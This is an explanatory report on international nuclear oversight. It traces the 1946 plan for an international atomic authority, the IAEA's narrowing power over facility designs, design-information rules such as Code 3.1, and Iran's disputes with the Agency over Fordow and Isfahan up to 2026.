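The Protocol allows the IAEA to draw a "broader conclusion" about a state, which covers the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities as well as the declared stock. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, nearly half of the states with the Protocol in force.

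Even the older kind of conclusion depends on access. The European Union notes that the IAEA could not verify some material that Ukraine had declared, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, and could not verify highly enriched uranium in Iran, because of a lack of cooperation from Iran. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for states that still use the original version of a shortened agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material. There were 15 such states in its report for 2024.

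### Who inspects under other treaties

The Uppsala study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues covers more than the IAEA and the OPCW. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, in which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with Uppsala University's treaty data. The study sorts its 99 compliance mechanisms by who inspects: the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. The share of institutional inspectors is 47.4% in treaties among many states, about ten times the 4.9% in two-party treaties.

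Inspection by the parties themselves can be very thorough. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send data continuously, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

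The study also counts clauses that protect "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other remote monitoring tools. All ten promises not to interfere with them, and all seven bans on hiding things from them, are in bilateral treaties. Yet the IAEA, which works under multilateral treaties, relied on information from national governments in both Iraq and North Korea. Without such clauses, an international inspectorate may depend on satellite images that other states have not promised to leave unobstructed.

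These results show which arrangements governments have accepted in treaties, but not how well those arrangements catch violations. A mechanism that nobody has ever used, such as the challenge inspection, can count as much as one in daily use. The study also gives percentages without the numbers behind them, which matters because the groups may be small. Nine mechanisms out of 19 would give 47.4%, and a tenth would make a majority.

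### Failures that earlier review could have prevented

Earlier review would have helped most at sites the state acknowledged. At Tuwaitha, a reviewer with plans for the whole research centre could have asked what the other buildings were for, and inspectors could have checked the answers on their next visit. At Yongbyon, a reviewer could have asked why a "laboratory" needed the capacity of a large reprocessing plant. If the plant had gone ahead anyway, the IAEA could have installed monitoring equipment before it opened and recorded each reprocessing operation, instead of working out the number afterwards from traces. But North Korea had built the plant before its safeguards agreement took effect, so such a review would have required an earlier agreement.

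Iraq's unfinished plants at Al Furat and Ash Sharqat are a less clear case. A duty to submit plans before construction would have removed Iraq's legal excuse for not reporting them, but Iraq would probably have ignored it. It was already hiding the plant at Tarmiya, which it had to report because the plant was operating with nuclear material. The duty would have helped mainly after the unfinished plants were discovered, because Iraq could not have claimed that its declaration was not yet due.

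Reviewing equipment sales might have done more, because it would not have depended on Iraq's honesty. Iraq imported centrifuge parts, power supplies for electromagnetic enrichment, and designs and machinery for a uranium conversion plant. If exporting governments had been required to report or approve those sales, the IAEA could have asked Iraq where the equipment was going. Inspectors would still have needed access to undeclared sites, because sales records can show that a programme may exist but not where it is.

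Neither early review nor inspection would have stopped South Africa, which built its weapons before it accepted comprehensive safeguards. A power to refuse the plant at Yongbyon would have been as hard to enforce as the special inspection was, because if North Korea had built the plant anyway, the matter would also have gone to the Security Council.

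## The 1946 plan for an international authority that would design and run nuclear plants

The most ambitious proposal for overseeing nuclear energy in advance came less than a year after Hiroshima, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a system of international control. To prepare the American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, which took technical advice from a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the board. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government published the board's report that March.

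### Why the consultants rejected inspection on its own

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants unanimously reject a system of promises and inspections as a route to security. Under this system, which was their starting point and the idea most people had at the time, states would promise not to make bombs but keep their own nuclear plants, and international inspectors would check them.

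The consultants proposed an international authority mainly because of rivalry between states. Peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps, so a state that legally ran a plutonium-producing reactor would already have done much of the work towards a bomb. Its rivals would know this, and fear would give them a reason to start secret programmes. The consultants thought that no police system, however ingenious, could withstand that pressure.

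Inspection would also be a heavy burden on both sides. The consultants cite an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion. Foreign inspectors would question staff of every rank, see industrial secrets, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps students worked. With every question, they would challenge the host nation's good faith in front of its own citizens, and there would be accusations of bribery and threats. The consultants expected Americans to dislike this as much as anyone.

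The consultants doubted that an inspectorate could recruit able scientists, who would not want a career of auditing and looking for signs of bad faith. Yet inspectors would have to know as much about the plants as the operators did, since they could not look for a process they had never heard of. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, for example, were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but someone might one day find a more compact method. An agency that only policed other people's work would soon be out of date, so the consultants wanted it to do research and run plants itself.

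They still considered inspection vital. Their aim was to change who did the dangerous work, so that inspectors would have much less to check.

### Dangerous work for the Authority, safe work for nations

Under the plan, a new Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything "intrinsically dangerous". *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* uses this term for any activity that helps solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Nations and companies could carry out all other activities.

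| Activity | Who would do it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium, a metal that can also be used to make nuclear explosives | The Authority | Ownership or lease of deposits, worldwide surveys |
| Enriching uranium, producing and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Its own plants, built to its own designs |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Monopoly |
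| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations and companies | Licence, design review, frequent visits |
| Small reactors for research or for making radioactive materials | Nations and companies | Licence, design approval, occasional visits |
| Use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | None needed for security |

"Denatured" fuel is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element, which makes it much harder to use in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes. The Authority would make this fuel and lease it to nations, and the leases would give the Authority's staff a right to visit the reactors.

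The licensing rules amounted to approval in advance. A nation that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice on improvements, and would then receive a licence and a lease of fuel. For power reactors, the Authority would make sure the operator could not easily convert the plant to produce plutonium. For example, the plant might have no space inside for extra uranium or thorium, and its iron or lead structure might be impossible to remove. The licences would go to nations, so the Authority would not deal directly with companies.

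The monopoly was meant to make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would not have to find out what each mine's output was for, as they would if nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an unauthorised mine a "red light". The same would apply to an unauthorised reactor for producing plutonium, even if its construction had only begun.

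### Plants designed and placed so that seizure would gain little

The Authority's monopoly created a new danger, because a government could seize the plants on its territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend them and thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so they relied on the plants' design and location instead.

The Authority would design its plants to be as safe as possible, keep stocks of bomb material small, and store material in denatured or dilute form where it could. It could also choose methods that were easy to audit. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that it might leave some ore deposits alone, or prefer one enrichment method to another, because the accounts would otherwise be too hard to check. This approach anticipates today's safeguards by design, except that the Authority would have had the power to make these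 choices itself.

The Authority would also guard against seizure by spreading its plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the government responsible would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. Other nations could use that time to respond, if necessary by arming themselves, so the plan ultimately relied on their ability to build bombs too.

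The Authority's plutonium reactors would also produce power. The consultants calculated that for every kilowatt from a licensed reactor, the plants that made its fuel would generate about one more. The Authority would therefore own the plants that produced about half of the world's nuclear electricity. These plants would be allocated among countries on security grounds, but each country could choose the site within its borders and distribute the power.

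### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposals. Baruch altered them before he addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946, and Wu (1972) traces the changes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a committee of the US House of Representatives.

Baruch's biggest addition to the plan was punishment for violations. The consultants had designed a warning system and left the response to governments. One of them imagined a ruler who expelled the Authority's staff from a plant and spent about a year making a bomb, while the other members went to war against him with conventional weapons. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months. He wanted the treaty to list violations and promise penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson's committee and the consultants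 all opposed this, apparently because they thought it unworkable in the political conditions of the time.

Baruch also weakened the plan for raw materials. American mining executives told him that international ownership would cause trouble over wages and management. John Hancock, a member of his delegation, argued that no country would give up a mine that was important to its economy just because the ore also contained uranium. The Authority would still own the uranium and thorium produced, but it would have only "dominion" over the deposits. Its controls would vary from place to place, and nations could go on mining.

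Baruch was stricter in other respects. He doubted that denaturing was as safe as the public believed, was less enthusiastic about national projects, and insisted on free access for inspectors. He paid less attention to the idea that the same people should develop the technology and inspect it.

### The order of the steps

The plan would take years to carry out, and in the meantime the United States would keep its bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* specifies only the first major step, control of raw materials, and leaves the order of most later steps to negotiation. It assures American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would still have plants operating on its territory.

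The consultants had not wanted to write about the transition because they feared that doing so would imply distrust of other countries and make the plan look like an American scheme. But Acheson's committee insisted. Vannevar Bush, an engineer on the committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Acheson's covering letter added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

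Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile once an adequate system was working, but American negotiators never defined "adequate." In July 1946, less than a month after his speech, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

### The Soviet counterproposals

On 19 June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing weapons within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. One committee would discuss the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure states complied. The United States would have given up its bombs before any system existed to stop others from making them. Wu quotes the historian Joseph Nogee, who considered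 this a set of principles and "no plan at all".

Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July, both as a whole and in their separate parts. He said that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty and could not guarantee peace. But he did not reject sanctions. According to *Atomic Energy Control*, an N.Z. Press Association report from the end of that month, he explained that under the Soviet plan they could be imposed by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto.

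The Soviet Union later softened its position on inspection. In proposals of June 1947 it accepted periodic international inspection of declared facilities, which nations would continue to own and run, but it refused to accept inspectors permanently stationed in a country. American officials thought the scheme was little more than bookkeeping. The majority of the UN commission complained that it did almost nothing about undeclared plants.

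The Soviet Union still rejected international ownership. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that the Authority would interfere in states' internal affairs. The economic part of this objection had a clear basis in the plan, since a foreign-run body would have owned large power plants on Soviet territory and decided how many there should be. Wu adds that the Soviet Union knew it had little voting support in the United Nations, and that the German invasion had worsened its long-standing fear of foreign intrusion.

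India, which has large thorium deposits and hoped to develop its own nuclear industry, also objected to international ownership of raw materials. The plan would have required it to give up control of its thorium before anyone knew what it would be worth.

### How the UN commission reached deadlock

The commission first asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. They reported in October 1946 that they found no basis in the available facts for supposing control was technically impossible, but they deliberately left politics aside. The Soviet representative called the conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of it American, was incomplete.

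At the end of December the commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. In its report, the commission made one concession to mining countries by stating that the Authority did not have to own mines or unmined ore.

A second report, in September 1947, proposed limits on the Authority's power. The Authority would hold nuclear materials and dangerous plants in trust for the member states. The treaty, not the Authority's staff, would determine how plants and stockpiles were distributed among countries, because that decision affected world security. The report also contained 21 proposals on inspectors' rights and limits, six of them about searches for secret plants. Some searches would require a warrant from a court or another official body.

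In one debate, the Soviet Union asked for the "destruction" of all atomic weapons, while the majority preferred "disposal", which meant dismantling the bombs and using their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The American delegate pointed out that the danger lay in this material, because someone could make new bombs from it. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control of the material separately from the destruction of the weapons, and the two sides could not agree on a definition of destruction.

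In May 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The General Assembly asked it to continue, but talks stopped in November 1949, two months after the world learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Whether the technical argument was sound

The consultants' central point has held up well: it is easier to detect a forbidden activity than to judge the purpose of a permitted one. Under the 1946 plan, Iraq's unfinished enrichment plants at Al Furat and Ash Sharqat would have been violations from the start. The consultants were also right that inspectors need to know the technology, as the misdirected search at Tarmiya later showed.

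*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* overestimates how visible cheating would be. It concludes that the whole effort from mine to bomb would be so vast that it "should be impossible to hide", but Iraq hid much of such an effort for years. The monopoly on raw materials would also have been weaker than its planners hoped. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium, and Wu notes that prospectors later found it in places where nobody had expected it in 1946.

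Denaturing was another weak point. In April 1946 twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including two of the consultants, issued a clarification of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had such a plant. Denaturing could therefore gain time only if somebody made sure that no secret separation plants existed. It works reasonably well for uranium, since low enriched uranium is in effect denatured, but poorly for plutonium, and the IAEA now applies its 8 kg threshold to almost all mixtures of plutonium isotopes.

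The promise of a year's warning depended on these measures. It also applied to building enough bombs to influence a war, rather than just one. The IAEA's conversion times for pure metal are so short that a government that had prepared in secret and then seized such metal could have had its first bomb long before the year was over.

The consultants' case against inspecting national plants was too strong as a general rule. The IAEA's record with declared material suggests that such inspections can work. But the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their bombs, so IAEA inspectors have never had to convince either that the other had none. The consultants proposed an international authority to solve that problem, and nobody has tested their proposal.

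### Whether control in advance caused the failure

The veto was the most public dispute, but resolving it would probably not have saved the plan. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, believed that Baruch's position gave the Soviet Union the "wrong reason" to oppose the plan, because the veto had little to do with how control would work. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. Exploring this offer would have moved the discussion away from the Security Council, but American negotiators did not do so. The United States was also inconsistent about the veto. In a 1948 report, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee observed that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up the veto over the use of armed force.

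The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about when the bombs should be eliminated, which Bechhoefer called "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. Each proposal required the other side to take the first serious risk. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its weapons work while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet proposal would have left the United States with neither bombs nor a working control system, and Soviet negotiators admitted they could not guarantee a second agreement to create one.

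Even with a different timetable and no sanctions, the Soviet Union would have had to accept foreign ownership of its most important nuclear plants, which it never showed any sign of doing. Ownership, the extreme form of control in advance, was therefore an obstacle by itself. But the Soviet Union also refused resident inspectors, and a system that relied mainly on inspection would have needed a great many of them. When Hancock suggested more inspection and less ownership, Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept that either.

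The Soviet Union had a further reason to resist any effective control, whether it began early or late. It was building its own bomb, and a working system would have stopped it while the Americans kept their experience and, for some years, their weapons. American officials thought they had time to insist on their terms because their estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need ranged from 5 to 25 years, but it succeeded three years after the talks opened.

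The plan's failure is strong evidence against international ownership between hostile great powers, but much weaker evidence against an international body that approves designs. The plan also included the licensing of reactors, but negotiators argued little about it, so the talks did not show whether states would have accepted licensing alone. In 1956 the IAEA's Statute gave the Agency a limited power to approve the design of nuclear plants that nations would own themselves.

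## The IAEA's power over the design of nuclear facilities

Article XII.A.1 of the IAEA's Statute gave the Agency the right to examine and approve the designs of reactors and other specialised facilities. The Agency could consider only whether a design would further any military purpose, whether it complied with health and safety standards, and whether it would allow safeguards to be applied effectively. It could not reject a design on the grounds that the reactor was a poor investment or that the country did not need the electricity.

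The Board of Governors could consider such matters earlier, when it decided whether to help with a project. Article XI required it to take into account the project's usefulness, the state's inability to get what it needed elsewhere, the special needs of poorer regions and "such other matters as may be relevant". These broad criteria gave the Agency wide discretion over its own help, although its power over the plant's design was narrow.

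Article XII also let the Agency approve a state's method of reprocessing used fuel, again on limited grounds. The Agency could require the state to deposit any plutonium it recovered beyond what it needed for research or for its reactors, a power that was a small remnant of the 1946 plan. The Agency had to return the material promptly when the state wanted it for those uses.

These powers applied only to projects the Agency assisted and to other arrangements whose parties had asked it to apply safeguards. Article III required the Agency to respect states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and to their agreements with the Agency. In practice, a state gave up some freedom over its designs only when it signed such an agreement.

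### The drafts of 1959 and 1960

The IAEA needed working rules once it had arranged to supply Japan with about three tons of natural uranium for a reactor. *The Safeguards* (1959), a memorandum from the Director General to the Board, proposed regulations under which a state would send the Agency plans showing the plant's floor layout, equipment, ventilation and drainage, along with details of the fuel, the instruments, and the dates of construction and first operation. The state would have to send these early enough for the Agency to comment on them.

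The Agency would then approve the design and any later change to it. Inspectors would visit during construction, more often for larger reactors, to check the features that affected safeguards. The Agency would also have to approve the state's safety procedures before the state could start working with the nuclear material. This was approval in advance in the strict sense, but it applied only to plants and materials that the Agency had supplied or that states had placed under its safeguards.

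The 1959 draft gave safety and the effective application of safeguards as the grounds for judging a design. It left out the Statute's first ground, military purpose, which the next draft restored. In January 1960 the Board asked experts from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to prepare a new version. Their report, the IAEA's *Safeguards Against Diversion* (1960), did not deal with safety. Under it, the Agency would approve a design only to make sure that it would not further any military purpose and would permit effective safeguards.

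The experts doubted that the first of these checks would work, writing in a footnote that it is "difficult" to determine from a design whether a facility can further a military purpose. A design shows what a plant can do, but most nuclear plants can do both civilian and military work. A reactor that makes isotopes for hospitals, for instance, can also produce plutonium. Engineers can more easily judge whether a design permits safeguards. For example, the plans show whether fuel could leave by a second exit that no camera covers.

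The Soviet and Czechoslovak experts nevertheless argued that the Agency should mainly determine whether a design was suited to peaceful use, and should not judge it on how easily inspectors could apply safeguards. They also wanted states to inform the Agency of later design changes without needing its approval. Both positions had some merit, since a useful reactor may be awkward to inspect, and builders change their plans often enough that requiring foreign approval each time could cause long delays. But the Agency could hardly tell at the outset whether a design would be put to peaceful use, and without the power to reject later changes, it could not have stopped a state from submitting an innocent design and then altering it.

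The group's Indian expert objected to the draft's safeguards on natural uranium and ordinary equipment, which he considered normal articles of commerce. The British expert thought the draft left too many questions for the Board to settle case by case. The draft excluded mines and ore-processing plants from safeguards, although the planners of 1946 had wanted international control to begin there.

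### Review instead of approval

In February 1965 the Board provisionally approved a revised system, which specialists call INFCIRC/66 after the number of the Agency circular containing it. The text is in the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965). Under paragraph 30, the Agency reviews the design of a reactor or other major nuclear facility "for the sole purpose" of satisfying itself that the facility will permit the effective application of safeguards. The Agency no longer judges a design on grounds of military purpose or safety under this system, and the word "review" has replaced "approve".

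Under paragraph 11, the Agency may not ask a state to stop building or operating a major facility unless the Board explicitly decides to. An inspector who finds a problem in the drawings therefore cannot halt the work, and neither can the Director General. The Board usually decides by simple majority, so a single government cannot block a request to stop, but it is still a request, not an order. Halting work on a half-built power station costs its owner money every day, and this caution seems to follow from paragraph 9, which requires the Agency to avoid hampering a state's economic or technological development when it applies safeguards.

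The 1965 system kept some influence for the Agency through the timing of the review. Under paragraph 31, the review had to take place as early as possible, and always before the Agency committed itself:

- For a project that the Agency assisted, the review came before the Board approved the project.
- For a plant that a state placed under safeguards voluntarily, or under a deal with another state, it came before the Agency took on responsibility for safeguards there.
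- For a plant that the Agency had not reviewed before, it came before any safeguarded material could move there.
- For a significant modification, it came before the work began.

If the review of an assisted project showed that inspectors could not do their job, the Board could still refuse to help. For a plant that a state had financed itself, the Agency could only decline to take on safeguards. Its refusal would matter if a foreign supplier had made safeguards a condition of selling fuel or equipment. The Agency's power to refuse had therefore moved from the design itself to assistance and to trade that depended on safeguards.

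The Board did not amend Article XII.A.1, which remains in the Statute. The 1965 document sets out how the Agency intended to use its powers, and its provisions bind a state only once a safeguards agreement incorporates them. Agreements of this type still cover particular plants and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan, which have not joined the NPT.

### What a state must tell the Agency under the model agreement

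The NPT greatly widened the Agency's task. A committee of governments, known as Committee 22, negotiated the model agreement on comprehensive safeguards in 1971, and the Agency published it as INFCIRC/153 (corrected version dated 1972). The agreement covers far more plants than the earlier system did, but it gives the Agency no power to approve their designs.

Paragraphs 42 to 48 cover design information. The state must provide it as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility, by a deadline set in a separate document (paragraph 42). The information must include the plant's purpose, capacity and location (paragraph 43), and the safety rules that inspectors must follow on the site (paragraph 44). The state must also give notice of relevant modifications early enough for the Agency to adjust its procedures (paragraph 45).

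Paragraph 46 allows the Agency to use the information only to plan safeguards. The most important use is to divide the plant into "material balance areas", for which inspectors can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. In a fuel factory, for instance, the store for incoming uranium might be one area and the production line another. If the factory were a single area, a loss on the production line could go unnoticed among the much larger quantities in the store. The Agency also uses the information to decide when the operator should take stock and which records to keep.

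The negotiators also protected commercial secrets. Under paragraph 8, the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job. If the state regards some drawings as particularly sensitive, the Agency's staff can study them on the state's premises. The drawings can stay there, to prevent leaks at the Agency's headquarters, provided that staff can consult them again when they need to.

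If the design makes verification difficult, the Agency can propose changes, add instruments or inspect more often, but it can't block the plant. Its strongest response is under paragraph 19, which allows the Board to find that the Agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, and to report this to the UN Security Council. It is then up to other governments to respond to the design, which they may have done nothing to influence while it was being planned.

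### How inspectors check a design on site

The Agency distinguishes between examining design information, which its staff can do at a desk, and verifying it, which they do at the plant. Paragraph 48 gives inspectors the right to visit for verification. The Agency regards this as a continuing right that does not depend on how far along construction is or whether nuclear material has arrived. Inspectors can therefore begin during construction, before the walls are closed up.

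IAEA inspectors compare the building with the drawings and look for differences that matter for safeguards, such as an extra door, a larger tank or a pipe missing from the plans. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, the Agency used a laser scanner to record pipework in rooms that radiation would later make inaccessible. Inspectors can use such a scan to detect later changes without checking every pipe by eye.

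Inspectors also check the tanks that will hold nuclear material in solution. They can watch the operator pour in known amounts of liquid and record the level after each one, so that they can later calculate the volume from the level. Suppose a tank with a declared volume of 1,000 litres actually holds 2% more, and the solution contains 5 grams of plutonium per litre. Every full tank then contains 100 grams more plutonium than the records show. After 80 fillings the difference is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors accepted the declared volume, a state could remove this plutonium without creating a gap in the accounts.

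Inspectors return after modifications and at intervals during the plant's life. Design verification and ordinary inspection support each other, because the reliability of a plant's accounts depends on how well inspectors know the equipment inside it. But the procedure starts with a declaration by the state, and its value depends heavily on when the state submits that declaration.

### Code 3.1 and the date when information is due

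Code 3.1 of the "subsidiary arrangements", a technical supplement that the Agency negotiates with each state, sets the deadline that paragraph 42 leaves open. The original version required design information "normally not later than 180 days" before a plant was due to receive nuclear material for the first time, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its Director General on Iran. By then a large plant is usually almost complete, and its owner is unlikely to alter the building to suit the inspectors.

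In 1992, after inspectors had found Iraq's unfinished enrichment plants, the Board changed the rule on when states must submit design information. The modified Code 3.1 requires states to send the first design information once they have decided to build. The Agency had already given up approving designs, but it was now entitled to see them years earlier.

The modified rule has two weaknesses. Because Code 3.1 is part of the subsidiary arrangements, each state had to agree to the new wording, which took more than a decade. The rule also applies from the moment a government decides to build, which outsiders can't easily observe. Satellites can photograph a building site, and inspectors can tell whether a plant contains uranium, but the date of the decision may appear only in the government's own files.

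Syria is the clearest example of the modified rule in use. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and the Agency later concluded that it was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria denied this. In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement by building the facility without declaring it and failing to provide design information under Code 3.1, and it reported the case to the Security Council. The Board did not need to prove that any nuclear material had gone missing. The rule helped the Board reach a legal finding, but the Council took no action.

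### Iran's change of rule and the plant at Fordow

Iran was among the last states with significant nuclear activities to accept the modified Code 3.1. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building a large nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to include enrichment plants. Under the old rule, Iran did not yet have to send the Agency design information for these plants, because they were still more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material. In February 2003 Iran agreed in an exchange of letters to follow the modified rule.

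Four years later, on 29 March 2007, Iran told the Agency that it was suspending the modified rule and going back to the version it had accepted in 1976. The Security Council had imposed further sanctions on Iran five days earlier. Iran's stated reason was that parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency replied the next day and asked Iran to reconsider. Under Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, the two sides can change the subsidiary arrangements only by agreement, and nothing in the text allows either side to suspend a provision on its own.

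The Agency's legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, analysed the dispute for the Board in March 2009 and reached a more cautious conclusion than either side. He considered Iran's conduct inconsistent with the subsidiary arrangements. But the safeguards agreement requires only that Iran provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material arrives, and for about two decades the Agency had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting that requirement. He therefore found it difficult to conclude that following the old rule was, in itself, a breach of the safeguards agreement. A breach of the agreement can lead to a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Security Council, while the consequences of breaching only the subsidiary arrangements are less clear.

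On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment site. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had already found it. The plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges there. Inspectors visited in late October to verify the design and found no centrifuges in place.

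Whether Iran had declared Fordow on time depended on which rule applied and when Iran had decided to build the plant. Iran said that it had allocated the site to its nuclear organisation in the second half of 2007 and planned to start operations in 2011. On those dates, its letter was more than a year early under the 180-day rule but about two years late under the modified rule. The Agency also had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If that construction was already for an enrichment plant, Iran would have been late even on its own view of which rule applied, because no one disputed that the modified rule was in force until March 2007. Iran replied that the tunnels had begun as a general emergency shelter, with no nuclear purpose.

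Iran's argument about parliament is weak, because international law does not normally let a government use its domestic procedures as an excuse for not following an agreement, and Iran had followed the modified rule for four years. Its stronger argument, which Rautenbach partly conceded, is that an agreement cannot require in 2009 what the same words did not require in 1990. The safeguards agreement provides for arbitration of such disputes, but neither side sought it, and no court or tribunal has decided the question.

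Fordow also supports the 1960 working group's doubts about judging a plant's purpose from its design. President Obama said that the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme. The arithmetic partly supports him, since 3,000 of Iran's centrifuges would have needed roughly 30 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but only months to turn low enriched uranium into enough material for a bomb. Iran replied that it had built a small, protected plant so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. Because the design fitted both accounts, an overseer with the power to refuse plants that would "further any military purpose" would have had to decide which government to believe.

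In November 2009 the Board called on Iran to suspend construction at Fordow. The 1965 system had required an explicit Board decision for this kind of request, though a different agreement governed Iran. Iran continued building, and by January 2012 it was enriching uranium there to nearly 20%.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six other governments provided for the redesign of a reactor at Arak. Under the deal, Iran also resumed applying the modified Code 3.1, but it stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the modified rule. Iran has since announced plans for several new reactors, some of them on its atomic energy organisation's website, but has not sent the Agency early design information for any of them.

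### The undisclosed location of the Isfahan plant

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. On the same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Agency arranged to inspect it on 13 June but cancelled the visit after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the Agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of the month.

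The inspectors have still not seen the plant or its plans. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story about the Agency's confidential report of 13 November 2026. The Agency states in that report that it does not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contains nuclear material, and that it is "increasingly concerned".

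The uncertainty is serious because the tunnels may also hold highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that shortly before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. Iran stored some of this material in the Isfahan tunnels. A nearby enrichment plant could bring it to weapons grade much faster than it could natural uranium. In February 2026 the Agency saw regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to inspect the area, but Iran refused. Iran has long denied that it wants a nuclear weapon, and the Agency has not reported that anyone is using the plant.

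The attacks of June 2025 also made much of the Agency's design information out of date. They damaged seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, so inspectors can no longer assume that the layout, equipment or contents match the last questionnaire. The Director General asked Iran for updated questionnaires on these facilities as one of the first steps towards resuming inspections (IAEA, 2025). In September 2025 Iran and the Agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for such reports and for inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution about its programme.

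Explaining its refusal of access, Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that applying them would conflict with its essential security interests. It made a fuller legal case in a note that September. *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران* (2026), from the Iranian news site Tabnak, reproduces the note in Persian. Iran argues in the note that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, and cites the drafting records of Committee 22 to dispute the Director General's statement that no circumstances can justify suspending the agreement.

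Its latest letter, dated 3 November 2026, refers to explicit, public threats by the American president to attack nuclear facilities again, according to a Persian version of the Agency's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, went further in a television interview that month, saying that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

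The Agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has proposed "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). But the Agency does not accept that Iran may suspend the agreement. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

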